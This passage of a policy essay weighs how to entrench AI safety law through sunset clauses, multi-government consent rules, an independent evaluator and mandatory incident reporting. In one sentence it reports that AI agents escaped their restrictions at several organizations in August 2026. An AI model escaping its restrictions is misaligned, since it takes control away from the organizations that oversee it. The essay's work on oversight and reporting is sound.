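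Madison also warned Jefferson that as a law's expiry date approached, there would be "the most violent struggles" between people who wanted to revive it and people who wanted to change it. If an AI safety law had an expiry date, its opponents might be able to end it just by delaying the renewal vote. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 amid a budget dispute, despite support from both parties. Congress revived it about six weeks later.

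An expiry date could make a consent rule counterproductive. If renewing an AI law needed the consent of seven provinces, any four could end it by doing nothing. At the invented prices used earlier, a company could end the law for $13 million, whereas even weakening it under the pension rule would cost $105 million.

Letting the consent rule expire while keeping the duties would be safer. Unless the governments renewed the protection, the duties would become ordinary law after, for example, six years, and Parliament could then change them by simple majority. Doran cites the legal scholar Julian Eule, who called this kind of temporary protection "transitory entrenchment". Six years is well under Jefferson's 19, and the limit would stop a mistake from lasting indefinitely. However, companies would know exactly when to lobby and could save their money for that year.

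### Protecting duties or protecting institutions

A consent rule could protect specific duties, such as a named test or a limit on releasing models. It could instead protect the ways governments learn about AI, such as an independent evaluator and a duty to report incidents.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how government by consent can be compatible with a constitution that restricts later consent. He answers in part that some restrictions make choice possible, much as the rules of grammar let people say things they otherwise could not. Similarly, voters can hardly decide whether to relax a testing duty if companies don't have to disclose their failures.

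| Objection | A named test or release limit | An evaluator's independence | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule may be mistaken | Applies fully | Mostly avoided if the evaluator can change its tests | Mostly avoided if governments can update the definition of an incident |
| Later voters may disagree | Applies fully | Partly avoided, since they can reject its advice but must keep it | Partly avoided, since both sides can use the reports |
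| Past voters bind later ones | Applies | Applies, but later voters keep most policy choices | Applies, but later voters keep most policy choices |
| A minority can block reform | Applies | Applies, and could protect a poor evaluator | Applies, and could stop wider reporting |

An evaluator is also harder to replace than a rule. A legislature can restore a repealed test in one bill, but a government that closes its testing office may need years to hire experts and rebuild secure ways of working with companies. This is a good reason to require other governments' consent before a government closes the office, shortens its directors' terms or takes away its right to publish. Requiring consent for budget cuts is harder to justify, because later voters might reasonably prefer to spend the money on hospitals.

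An evaluator could come under the same industry influence as the technical body described earlier, and entrenchment would then shield it from reform. To reduce this risk, the law could protect the evaluator's independence while letting governments dismiss its directors for misconduct and commission outside reviews without special consent.

Incident reporting has fewer such problems. In August 2026, after AI agents had escaped their restrictions at several organizations, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory reports, the power to investigate serious incidents and more information about how companies use AI internally. A reporting duty limited to products already on sale could miss a failure inside the company, so a law should not freeze its definition of an incident. A consent rule could protect the duty to report while letting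 a legislature widen the definition by simple majority.

Opponents of regulation might still object that more information and expertise would tempt officials to regulate more. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They think that testing and reporting add little to a government's power to threaten its own citizens, whereas emergency powers over AI companies could be badly abused.

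Information alone cannot stop a dangerous release. An evaluator might warn that a model could help someone build a biological weapon just after the legislature had repealed the only duty that would have delayed the model's release. If severe harm could follow within weeks, a report would come too late. Legislators who take that possibility seriously would have reason to also protect a broad duty to test models before release, and to let that protection expire every few years unless governments renewed it.
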